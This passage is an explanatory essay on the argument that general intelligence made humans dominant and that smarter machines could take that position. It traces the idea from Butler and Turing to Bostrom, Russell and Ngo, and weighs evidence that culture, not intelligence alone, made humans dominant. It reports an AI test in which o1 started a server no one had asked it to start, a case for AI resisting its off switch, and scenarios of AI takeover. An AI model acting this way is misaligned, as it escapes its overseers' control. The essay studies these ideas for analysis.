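# "Humanity's Special Power": General Intelligence as the Source of Human Dominance

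## What does the chapter argue?

"Humanity's Special Power" is the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a machine smarter than people. He soon shifted its focus to the dangers of such machines, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025). Soares joined MIRI in 2014 and is now its president. The book argues that a machine smarter than people, if built with anything like present methods, will kill everyone.

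The first chapter contributes to that case by arguing that humans dominate other species because of general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that neither evolution nor an engineer prepared the mind for. It concludes that machines with more general intelligence would take this advantage away.

The chapter opens with a parable in which gods sponsor rival species, and one god backs the hominids, the group of apes that includes humans and their ancestors, because of their brains. Although it isn't evidence, the parable takes the reader back to a time before the outcome was known, when someone judging by teeth and muscle would have had little reason to bet on the hominids. Other chapters also begin with parables, which the reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* found often effective but needlessly self-referential.

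### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence in terms of "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A superintelligence, then, is a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of either kind.

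The definition deliberately leaves out mechanism. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, neither the stock market nor the chess program Stockfish resembles a brain, yet the market predicts short-term share prices across thousands of companies better than any individual does, and Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate better than any human player.

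Predictions can be checked against what happens, but there is no comparable test for the choice of which outcome to pursue, and this difference matters for the rest of the book.

Scoring predictions takes some care, though. Suppose an engineer rewards a program in proportion to the number it attaches to whatever turns out to be true. The program will learn to attach an enormous number to every possibility. If the engineer then requires the numbers to add up to no more than 100 percent, the program will learn to put all 100 on the most likely outcome, even when the real chance is 80 percent. Doing so scores 1 eight times in ten, for an average of 0.8, while an honest report of 80 and 20 averages only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the rule rewards overconfidence. (The supplement gives 0.64, which omits the second term, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

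Scoring by the logarithm of the probability fixes this. If the true chance is p and the program reports q, its average score is p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q), which is largest exactly when q = p. With a true chance of 80 percent, reporting 80 percent scores about −0.50 on average, reporting 90 scores −0.54 and reporting 70 scores −0.53. If the program reports 100 percent and the event then fails to happen, the penalty is infinite.

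Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total however the question is divided. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to a blue sky, and 0.9 to dry ground if the sky is blue, assigns 0.72 to both together, and ln 0.72 = ln 0.8 + ln 0.9. Developers train language models with this kind of score, applied to predictions of the next piece of text.

Two minds that start with the same information should come to agree as they get better at predicting, because they are predicting the same reality. Any competent system that watches the sky through a webcam will expect it to be blue, grey or black. More data and computing power may correct a wrong prediction without anyone having to find the fault.

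Being skilled at steering does not lead people toward the same goals. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled and still have opposing aims. Judging how well someone steers therefore requires knowing what they want. Whether someone ordered a pizza well, for instance, depends on which toppings they like.

The authors back this with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Roughly, if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency, it behaves as though it gave each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility, Σ p(x)·u(x). The probabilities answer to the facts, while the utilities can be almost anything. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given; Leonard Savage extended the result to an agent's own beliefs in 1954.)

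An agent that breaks the conditions wastes something. Aesop's fox leaps for the grapes, misses, and decides they were sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, either the leap or the refusal was a mistake. No real mind is perfectly efficient, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the theorem only that a mind that does hard things well must be doing both belief-like and preference-like work, even if in a tangled form.

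The chapter also allows that much of the skill of steering toward a goal may be the same for everyone, just as a driving instructor can teach pupils without knowing where they will eventually want to go. But the goal itself can still vary, and no simple score measures whether a machine is pursuing the one its makers intended.

### What makes intelligence general

Prediction and steering alone cannot explain human dominance, because the chess engine Stockfish steers very well but only in chess. The explanation must also include generality.

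On the supplement's page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate general intelligence by comparing humans with two animals. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either, in metal craft they designed. Evolution did not adapt them to the air or the deep ocean, and their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind's generality should be judged by how much it can learn, rather than how much it already knows.

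General intelligence comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers or buy milk. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, belongs to a more general family. A variant of its algorithm broke records in chess, and the same approach also mastered Atari video games.

According to GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, AlphaGo plans only within the legal moves of Go and cannot learn any other domain. This seems to conflict with the previous description, but the two are compatible if we distinguish the trained program, which could only play Go, from the method that produced it, which could be adapted to produce players of other games.

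The same entry uses AlphaGo to illustrate how generality adds power. AlphaGo could not telephone its opponent in the middle of the night to leave him tired for the next day's match. A general mind with the same aim might work out that its opponent is human, that humans need to sleep, and that a ringing phone interrupts sleep. The final position on a real board depends on these things as well as on the moves, so a planner that understands more domains has more ways to influence the result.

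The supplement uses two newcomers to a town to illustrate how a mind might come to be general. Alice memorises separate routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map, so she can get anywhere in town, though Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows.

To travel directly between any two of 20 places, Alice must learn 20 × 19 = 380 one-way routes, and adding a twenty-first place means learning 40 more. Beth needs only one map, and she adds the new place with a single mark. She can also use the map to avoid rush-hour traffic, and what she has learned might even help her lay out streets for another town. The authors suggest that learning like Beth's is part of what humans have and mice mostly lack.

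Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an illustration and that no mature formal theory of generality exists. They can say that a mind is more general if it predicts and steers across a wider range of environments, but they can't measure that range in a way that would make this a formal definition.

There has been at least one serious attempt, which they cite in a note. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of "universal intelligence":

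Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over all environments μ in a set E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. An agent's intelligence is its performance summed over all these environments, with simpler ones given more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A general learner does well in many more of these environments than a chess program does.

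Nobody can work out an agent's exact score on this measure, because no procedure computes K for every environment. The weights also depend on which programming language one picks. The formula settles what counts as steering well, a question the book leaves open, because each environment specifies its own rewards. Even an exact score would not explain how humans came to have general intelligence, and the chapter offers nothing firmer on that question than its discussion of Alice and Beth.

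### The premises

Set out in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humans dominate the Earth's other species: they decide what happens to those species and their surroundings far more than any other species does. (Empirical.)
2. Humans hold this position because of their general intelligence. (Empirical, and a claim about causes.)
3. General intelligence is a kind of work, and machines can do it as well as brains. (The first half is definition, the second empirical.)
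4. Human ability is not the ceiling, and machines could go far beyond it. (Empirical.)
5. When dominance rests on general intelligence, it passes to whoever has much more of it. (Empirical, and a generalisation from few cases.)

Conclusion: machines with much more general intelligence than humans would take over the advantage that humans now hold.

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell made earlier versions of this argument. Premise 1 is not about numbers or biomass, and bacteria do very well on both. Cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, is a serious alternative to Premise 2.

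For premise 4, the book points to machines' speed, memory and ability to be copied. In *The Problem*, MIRI's own researchers (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) add the precedent of Go programs, which within a single year went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least direct evidence. Intelligence raised humans above species that had little of it, but this does not strictly imply that a still more intelligent newcomer would displace a species already in charge.

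The conclusion also concerns only what machines could do, and leaves open what they would want. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* divides the book's explicit case into three claims: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The first chapter addresses only the first claim. Someone could accept every premise above and still expect the machines to be kind, or to have no aims of their own.

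Chapters 3 to 5 discuss what an AI would want. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines the argument that developers train a system on its outward behaviour, which does not determine its inner drives. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar, and they went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. A system with strange drives might then harm people without any ill will, as people harm orangutans by clearing their forests.

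The chapter also leaves open how quickly such machines might arrive. Collier considers a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability essential to the authors' certainty, and complains that it gets two sentences in the introduction and no defence. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments do not depend on such a leap. The five premises do not mention speed of arrival, so he seems to be right as far as this chapter goes.

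### Objections to the definition

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. They explain this in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, replying to readers who object that the cleverest people do not run the world and that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars do much better. They accept that observation, but point out that charisma and aiming a rifle are also the work of a brain.

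GreaterWrong's entry also distinguishes general intelligence from IQ. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds fly at all, and would learn little from a test that ranked pigeons by how well they fly.

A related worry is that "smarter" means nothing when abilities are so varied. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, neither is clearly smarter. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* answers that the comparison is no longer hard when one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand. The argument requires machines to surpass people at a wide range of skills of great practical importance, which doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

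These replies settle what the word covers, but the wider definition makes superintelligence harder for machines to reach, since a program that was brilliant at mathematics and hopeless with people would not count. The original observation also still has some force. People's brains are much alike, and among people power also comes from money, allies and institutions, which is presumably why the cleverest so often lose. Premise 5 therefore requires a gap in intelligence closer to the one between humans and mice than to the one between a professor and a president.

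The reviewer for Reason, an American libertarian magazine, makes the more damaging charge that the definition assumes what the book sets out to prove. Understanding and acting are distinct capacities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. If "intelligence" includes steering by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, without anyone having to show that real systems will be like that.

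The chapter answers that very good prediction itself requires steering. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires discovering new physics, which means designing experiments, building apparatus and changing course if, for example, the magnets are too weak. Even deciding what to think about next is a small act of planning. Reason's reviewer read this argument and was not persuaded, objecting that it shows only that a system which cannot act will fail at certain predictions. Running experiments would make a weather model more accurate, but the model still would not control the weather.

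The rejoinder is right about the weather example. A system can plan experiments without planning anything else, and the authors' answer does not show that its planning must extend to other things. But the charge of circularity goes too far. A definition cannot make Google Maps an agent. A system that predicts brilliantly but steers nothing falls outside the book's definition of superintelligence, so the five premises do not apply to it.

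The definition cannot settle the remaining engineering question, which is whether developers could build a machine that answers questions better than any human and pursues nothing beyond the answer, and whether they would be content with it. The reviewer for The Argument thinks that most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this question, and that the book contains little argument on it.

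However, Reason's reviewer is out of date on present systems. He or she describes language models as prediction without steering, unable to act in the world, and says that engineers write the planning parts of AI "agents" by hand as conventional software. As of 2026, developers train language models by trial and error on long tasks, so that much of the planning happens inside the trained network, and then let them operate computers.

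Signs of this were already there when the book came out. AI Frontiers' summary recounts a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one server. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the task, though nobody had trained or asked it to do that. The Argument's reviewer noted that by 2025 companies had agents running social media accounts and vending machines, mostly badly, and were spending billions of dollars to improve them.

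## Where did the argument come from?

Versions of the argument are much older than AI. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made one in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

### Butler and Turing

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) was a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius". It treats machines as a new kingdom of life that developed, from the lever to the engines of a giant steamship, far faster than animals or plants ever did. In Butler's account, usefulness to people drives this development, as natural selection does among animals. He argues that people are themselves building the creature that will succeed them in "the supremacy of the earth". He says machines are gaining a self-acting power that will be to them what intellect has been to humans.

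Butler already credited human supremacy to intellect, but only in passing, and he did not separate it from virtue. His machines surpass people in self-control as well as in power, and never feel envy or greed. He expected humans to become to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Humans would be treated well, because machines would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. He conceded that machines might one day reproduce without help, and would then no longer have this reason to treat humans well. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It's hard to tell how serious he was.

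Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, returned to the subject in two radio talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast by the BBC in May 1951, he explained why a machine might do what a brain does, which Butler had simply assumed. A digital computer can imitate any other machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated. If the brain is such a machine, a computer with enough memory and the right programme will behave like a brain. Turing guessed that such a computer would need to be at least a hundred times larger than the one at Manchester, and admitted that nobody knew how to write the programme.

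Turing thought that a machine that could think might think better than people, "and then where should we be?" He believed the species would feel greatly humbled even if people kept the machine subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. He compared the danger to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which people had stopped worrying about because those animals had not grown much cleverer despite living alongside humans for so long. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

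Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. He argued that machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. People would therefore "have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave almost no argument that machines able to outthink people would also come to control them.

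### The Squishy Things

Yudkowsky tried to make that step believable in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), a short essay that resembles the parable of the gods in the 2025 book. An observer five million years ago would have seen an endless arms race between claws, shells and venoms. Humans, whom the essay calls "Squishy Things", had none of these.

An observer who considered only what bodies can do could have given sensible-sounding reasons why early humans would never amount to much. Cutting stone takes steel, there were no steel blades, and no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. Fingers are too big to rearrange DNA. Flying between continents would take another ten million years of evolution. The observer would have overlooked tools, and the tools that make them.

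Yudkowsky uses the story to answer people who think that an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet, or who ask where it would get money. The first humans had no money either. They invented it, and it works only among humans. But the story makes early humans sound more helpless than they were, since they had grasping hands and could throw well and run long distances.

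The essay also tries to explain why readers find the power of intelligence hard to believe. Promising a trip to Mars is exciting, but promising Mars along with a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for cancer and ageing "just sounds wrong". Yudkowsky replies that humans have already used a single faculty to tame fire, cultivate wheat, build aeroplanes and cure smallpox.

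One item on his list, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, now exists. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

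The proof is good evidence that machines can help solve problems that people had been unable to solve for more than a century. It is weaker evidence about power, because a proof requires only thought and computing time, while a cure for cancer also requires laboratories, patients and permission.

### Gorillas and the second species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with a more compact version of the argument. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. Bostrom calls the human advantage in general intelligence modest, but it led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and it compounded because each generation built on what the last had achieved. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence.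 He adds that humans have one advantage, which is making the first move.

Yudkowsky's essay describes a power inside the skull. Bostrom's account makes an important addition, the compounding of knowledge over many generations. The brain started the process and accumulated knowledge carried it on, which leaves open how much of the result to credit to each.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, named the comparison "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and he doubts that gorillas would be pleased with the result. The problem is whether humans can keep control in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

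Russell also uses apes to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who thought abilities were too varied for "smarter" to mean anything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, but this has helped them little. Russell writes that apes and whales survive only because "we deign to allow it".

A comparison this short hides a good deal, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set out to spell it out. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) he calls it the "second species" argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AIs will eventually be better at the tasks by which people keep that control. If they don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful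 "species" on Earth. Ngo defends four claims, and holds that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance of all of them coming true:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

The first and fourth claims cover roughly the same ground as the chapter by Yudkowsky and Soares. The second and third concern the machines' goals. Ngo was most confident in the first claim, followed by the fourth, and least confident in the second. He thought that intelligence alone did not explain human success, because humans also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive. A very intelligent machine might lack that drive.

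The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later reduced the argument to a premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but still finds it useful when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. The same seems true of the gorilla comparison, which makes the danger vivid but needs a longer argument to establish it.

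### One analogy, several conclusions

All these writers except Turing, who does not discuss the matter, trace human dominance to intelligence, but they don't mean quite the same thing by the word. Yudkowsky counts charisma and the invention of money as examples of intelligence. Bostrom and Ngo treat technology and social organisation as products of intelligence that were then responsible for much of human dominance themselves. Russell makes the broadest claim in his preface, that "everything civilization has to offer is the product of our intelligence".

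They differ much more over what to do. Turing proposed only the off switch, and Bostrom hoped that people would use their first move well. Russell wants to change what engineers build. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he blames the danger on the field's usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and leaving it to work out how to achieve it. Any such machine, even one whose only objective is to fetch coffee, has a reason to disable Turing's off switch because, as Russell puts it in his book, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

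Russell instead proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. He and his colleagues used a simple model, the off-switch game, to show why such a machine might accept correction.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. If the machine goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will stop it if the plan is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, for a plan of uncertain value u, E[max(u, 0)] is never less than either E[u] or 0, so the machine never lowers the expected value by letting the owner decide.

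The result depends on the owner recognizing a bad plan. The benefit also disappears as the machine becomes certain of what people want, even if it is wrong. In practice, engineers could more easily write uncertainty about human preferences into a system with separate parts that they understand. In 2022 Russell expected AI to move towards such systems and away from relying on large neural networks trained end to end, but the leading systems of 2026 are still large trained networks.

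Yudkowsky and Soares draw a blunter conclusion from the same comparison, that governments should agree internationally to stop developing superintelligence. In *Human Compatible*, Russell had considered a retreat from AI research but thought it unlikely because people would have to give up so much. He later estimated that using general-purpose AI to raise everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a developed country would be worth $13.5 quadrillion.

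The comparison with gorillas suggests that it is unwise to create a more capable rival with aims of its own. People could avoid this either by controlling the rival's aims or by not creating it, and the comparison does not settle the disagreement over which to do. The choice depends largely on whether people can give a machine the aims they intend.

### "But we design them"

The gorilla analogy is weakest here, because humans design AI systems and gorillas did not design humans. Developers choose an AI's training data, reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, and can withdraw a model that behaves badly. Gorillas chose nothing about human motives, ran no tests on early humans and had no way to switch them off.

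Dogs may be a better comparison than gorillas. People bred wolves into animals that mostly want to please them, and Butler himself thought that machines survive by being useful to people. By that reasoning, developers and customers will select for obedience. But the breeders were much cleverer than the dogs and could tell a tame animal from one that was only waiting for its chance. Developers would have to make the same judgement about machines cleverer than themselves.

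The usual reply to the objection is that designing a system does not guarantee control over what it wants. Turing partly anticipated this reply in 1951, when he discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that a computing engine can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. He agreed that a machine does only what people order, but denied that they must understand what their orders will lead to. The point applies more strongly to modern AI, because developers set up a training process and see what behaviour it produces, rather than writing out a neural network's behaviour themselves.

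Control can fail in two ways. Russell mostly worries that people will ask for the wrong thing, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and it drives there at 180 miles per hour. Ngo, like Yudkowsky and Soares, worries that a system may not adopt even a well-chosen objective. He recommends thinking of the training objective as a tool that shapes a system's motives, rather than as the goal it will end up with.

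In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues found experimental evidence for the second kind of failure. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Placing the coin at random during training largely fixes this, but developers have to anticipate the problem first.

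This evidence shows that training can miss its target, but not that it usually does or that developers will fail to notice, and the prediction that everyone will die needs something closer to that. The objection also has limits, because giving machines good aims would make them safe but would not return the advantage to humans, who would depend on the machines' goodwill much as gorillas depend on conservationists. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Russell remarks that people who quote Good usually leave out that condition.

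### Intelligence as a title to rule

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave has a different criticism, about why the argument sounds so natural. In a 2017 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he traced a long Western tradition of believing that intelligence gives people the right to rule. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature because they were deficient in reason. Europeans later used supposed differences in intelligence to justify ruling the peoples they colonised, men used such differences to exclude women from public life, and eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who should have children. Cave suggests that people who have absorbed this tradition will expect cleverer machines to rule them.

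Butler's letter fits the diagnosis well, since his machines are morally better than the humans they replace. The roboticist Hans Moravec fits it too. Russell cites him as holding that more intelligent machines somehow deserve to inherit the planet. Russell rejects that view because he thinks a world without conscious beings would contain nothing of value, but he still fears the machines.

It is consistent to do both, because the argument is about what more intelligent machines could do, not what they would be entitled to do. Humans did not need a right to rule gorillas to destroy their forests. Cave's history can therefore explain why many readers so quickly accept the step from greater intelligence to control, and it gives them a reason to ask for better evidence. It cannot show that the step is false, because people can believe true things for bad reasons.

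## Did general intelligence make humans dominant?

The argument starts from the claims that humans dominate other species and that general intelligence is the reason. Whether humans are dominant depends on how dominance is measured.

### Weight, survival and control

Humans make up a tiny share of life on Earth by weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants account for about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria for about 70 billion (though this figure could be off by a factor of ten), and humans for 0.06 billion, or about one part in 9,000 of the total. Termites weigh about as much as humans, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill.

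Among mammals, the picture is very different. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together, according to Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts wild mammals at about 60 million. (These are body weights, not weights of carbon.)

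But a species' total weight is a poor measure of its power. Livestock outweigh humans and have almost no control over their own lives. The chapter's claim is about control over other species, which whales illustrate better because their numbers have depended so much on human decisions. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that hunting cut the total mass of marine mammals to about a fifth of its earlier level. Governments then agreed to stop most commercial whaling, and marine mammals have recovered a little.

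Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, proposes measuring success by how long a lineage lasts, a measure on which humans do badly. He thinks people who judge success by technology favour what their own species happens to be good at. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion years.

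Klotz adds that brains do not seem to help in a catastrophe. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about three-quarters of all species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that saved them. Large-brained mammals today face a higher risk of extinction than other mammals because they breed slowly.

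The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided because it sets a group of related genera against one species. The genus *Homo* is over two million years old, and primates are far older. Klotz also admits to survivorship bias in the example. Horseshoe crabs come to mind because they survived, while countless equally simple lineages died out. Unlike humans, no species in past mass extinctions could detect an approaching asteroid.

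Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant, so his view does not contradict the chapter. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted the dinosaurs, but people now catch them for bait and bleed them to test medicines for contamination, and the crabs' future depends partly on whether people stop. Cyanobacteria once filled the atmosphere with oxygen, arguably a bigger change than any humans have made, but they could not have foreseen the result or chosen to stop.

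Klotz's point does show that dominance is different from safety. Within about a century, humans have endangered their own species by acquiring nuclear weapons and beginning to learn how to engineer pathogens. Horseshoe crabs have never posed such a threat to themselves. Intelligence has given humans control for a short time, and nobody knows whether it will help them survive in the long run.

### The case for culture

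A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum thread on GreaterWrong, points out that among other animals, more intelligence does not always bring more control. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them, and chimpanzees do not dominate the forest. Several people in the thread suggest that cumulative culture separates humans from other animals, because over generations it becomes more than any individual could have invented.

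*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that human brilliance comes "not from our innate brainpower or raw computational capacities" but from sharing information across communities and generations. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, had already made the best-known case for this view in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016).

In Henrich and Muthukrishna's account, brains and culture drove each other's growth. Once a group knew something worth learning, such as how to make a fire or which roots to soak before eating, good learners did better than poor ones, so natural selection favoured bigger brains and longer childhoods. Better learners kept more of what their elders knew and added more to it, which made learning even more valuable. Over about two million years, human ancestors gained some 56 billion neurons, which they think served mainly for learning from others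 rather than for solving problems alone.

Human skulls stopped getting larger roughly 200,000 years ago, probably because larger heads made birth too dangerous. Knowledge could still grow because people specialised, so no one person had to know all of it.

A larger population also makes more lucky discoveries and is less likely to lose a craft when its experts die. Suppose each expert has a 20 percent chance of dying without passing the craft on, independently of the others. With two experts, the chance of losing it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. With five, it is about 0.03 percent.

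Culture also makes individuals better at thinking. Many societies once counted "one, two, three, many". Today a child who has learned fractions and decimals can solve problems that the cleverest adults in those societies could not have solved. The wheel, which seems obvious now, may have had only one inventor.

Bostrom also said that human knowledge compounded, but he put the cleverer brain first. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* reverses the order, saying that it was "our culture that gave us large brains". If selection worked in a loop, with culture favoring larger brains and larger brains producing more culture, there may be no good answer to which came first.

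### What the experiments found

Henrich likes to tell stories about lost explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the jungle of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. The men were experienced in the wild, but when their only fishhook broke they could not make another that worked. They ate poisonous plants and a toxic toad. Six died before a British party, with Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the rest. The Cuna had lived well in that forest for centuries, and monkeys with much smaller brains were thriving in it.

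The story shows that a human brain is of little use in an unfamiliar forest without the right inherited knowledge. It is weaker evidence about where that knowledge came from. The Cuna had many generations to acquire it, while Strain's men had only weeks. A monkey would never have learned to build a canoe, however long it lived beside the Cuna.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, the children and chimpanzees succeeded about 68 percent of the time and the orangutans 59 percent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children scored about 74 percent and the apes about half that. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have special skills for learning from other people, which then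 help them with everything else, rather than simply having more general intelligence than apes.

This conclusion is open to doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported the same for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score about the same, the tests may be too coarse to detect differences in general intelligence, and a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is then weak evidence that they are equally intelligent.

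In some other studies, children also did better on physical tasks. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites several, and adds that researchers have tested few children outside Westernised, industrial societies. Age is also a problem, because the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) cites a rule of thumb from the psychologist David Premack that great apes normally get no further than a child of three and a half. Children keep developing, and a test at two and a half cannot show whether this is because of their brains or what adults teach them.

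In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested accumulation more directly, using a puzzle box that opened in three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin monkey reached it in 53 hours. Three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached it. The successful children taught and copied one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees and monkeys did almost none of this.

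The difference is striking, but it may be one of degree. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary had failed to work out a several-step task on their own in three months, but 14 of them then learned it from trained companions. So chimpanzees can sometimes learn skills from others that they fail to invent, though nobody has seen them keep building one such advance on another for long.

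Other experiments examined how people lose skills. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put players into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and had them make virtual arrowheads, which were easy, and fishing nets, which were hard. Smaller groups were more likely to lose the ability to make the net, and larger groups more often improved on the design they started with. In a 2014 experiment that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, chains of participants learned to tie climbing knots or edit an image. In some chains, each participant could learn from five members of the previous "generation", and in others from only one. By the last generation, the worst performer among those with five teachers was better than the best among those with one.

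Henrich and Muthukrishna take this as proof that the "collective brain" outweighs any differences between individual brains. That may be true among people, but every participant was human, so the experiment compared groups with similar brains and did not test how groups of chimpanzees would do. The real-world evidence is also disputed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that population size is a poor explanation for changes in past societies' tools.

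### Apes raised by humans

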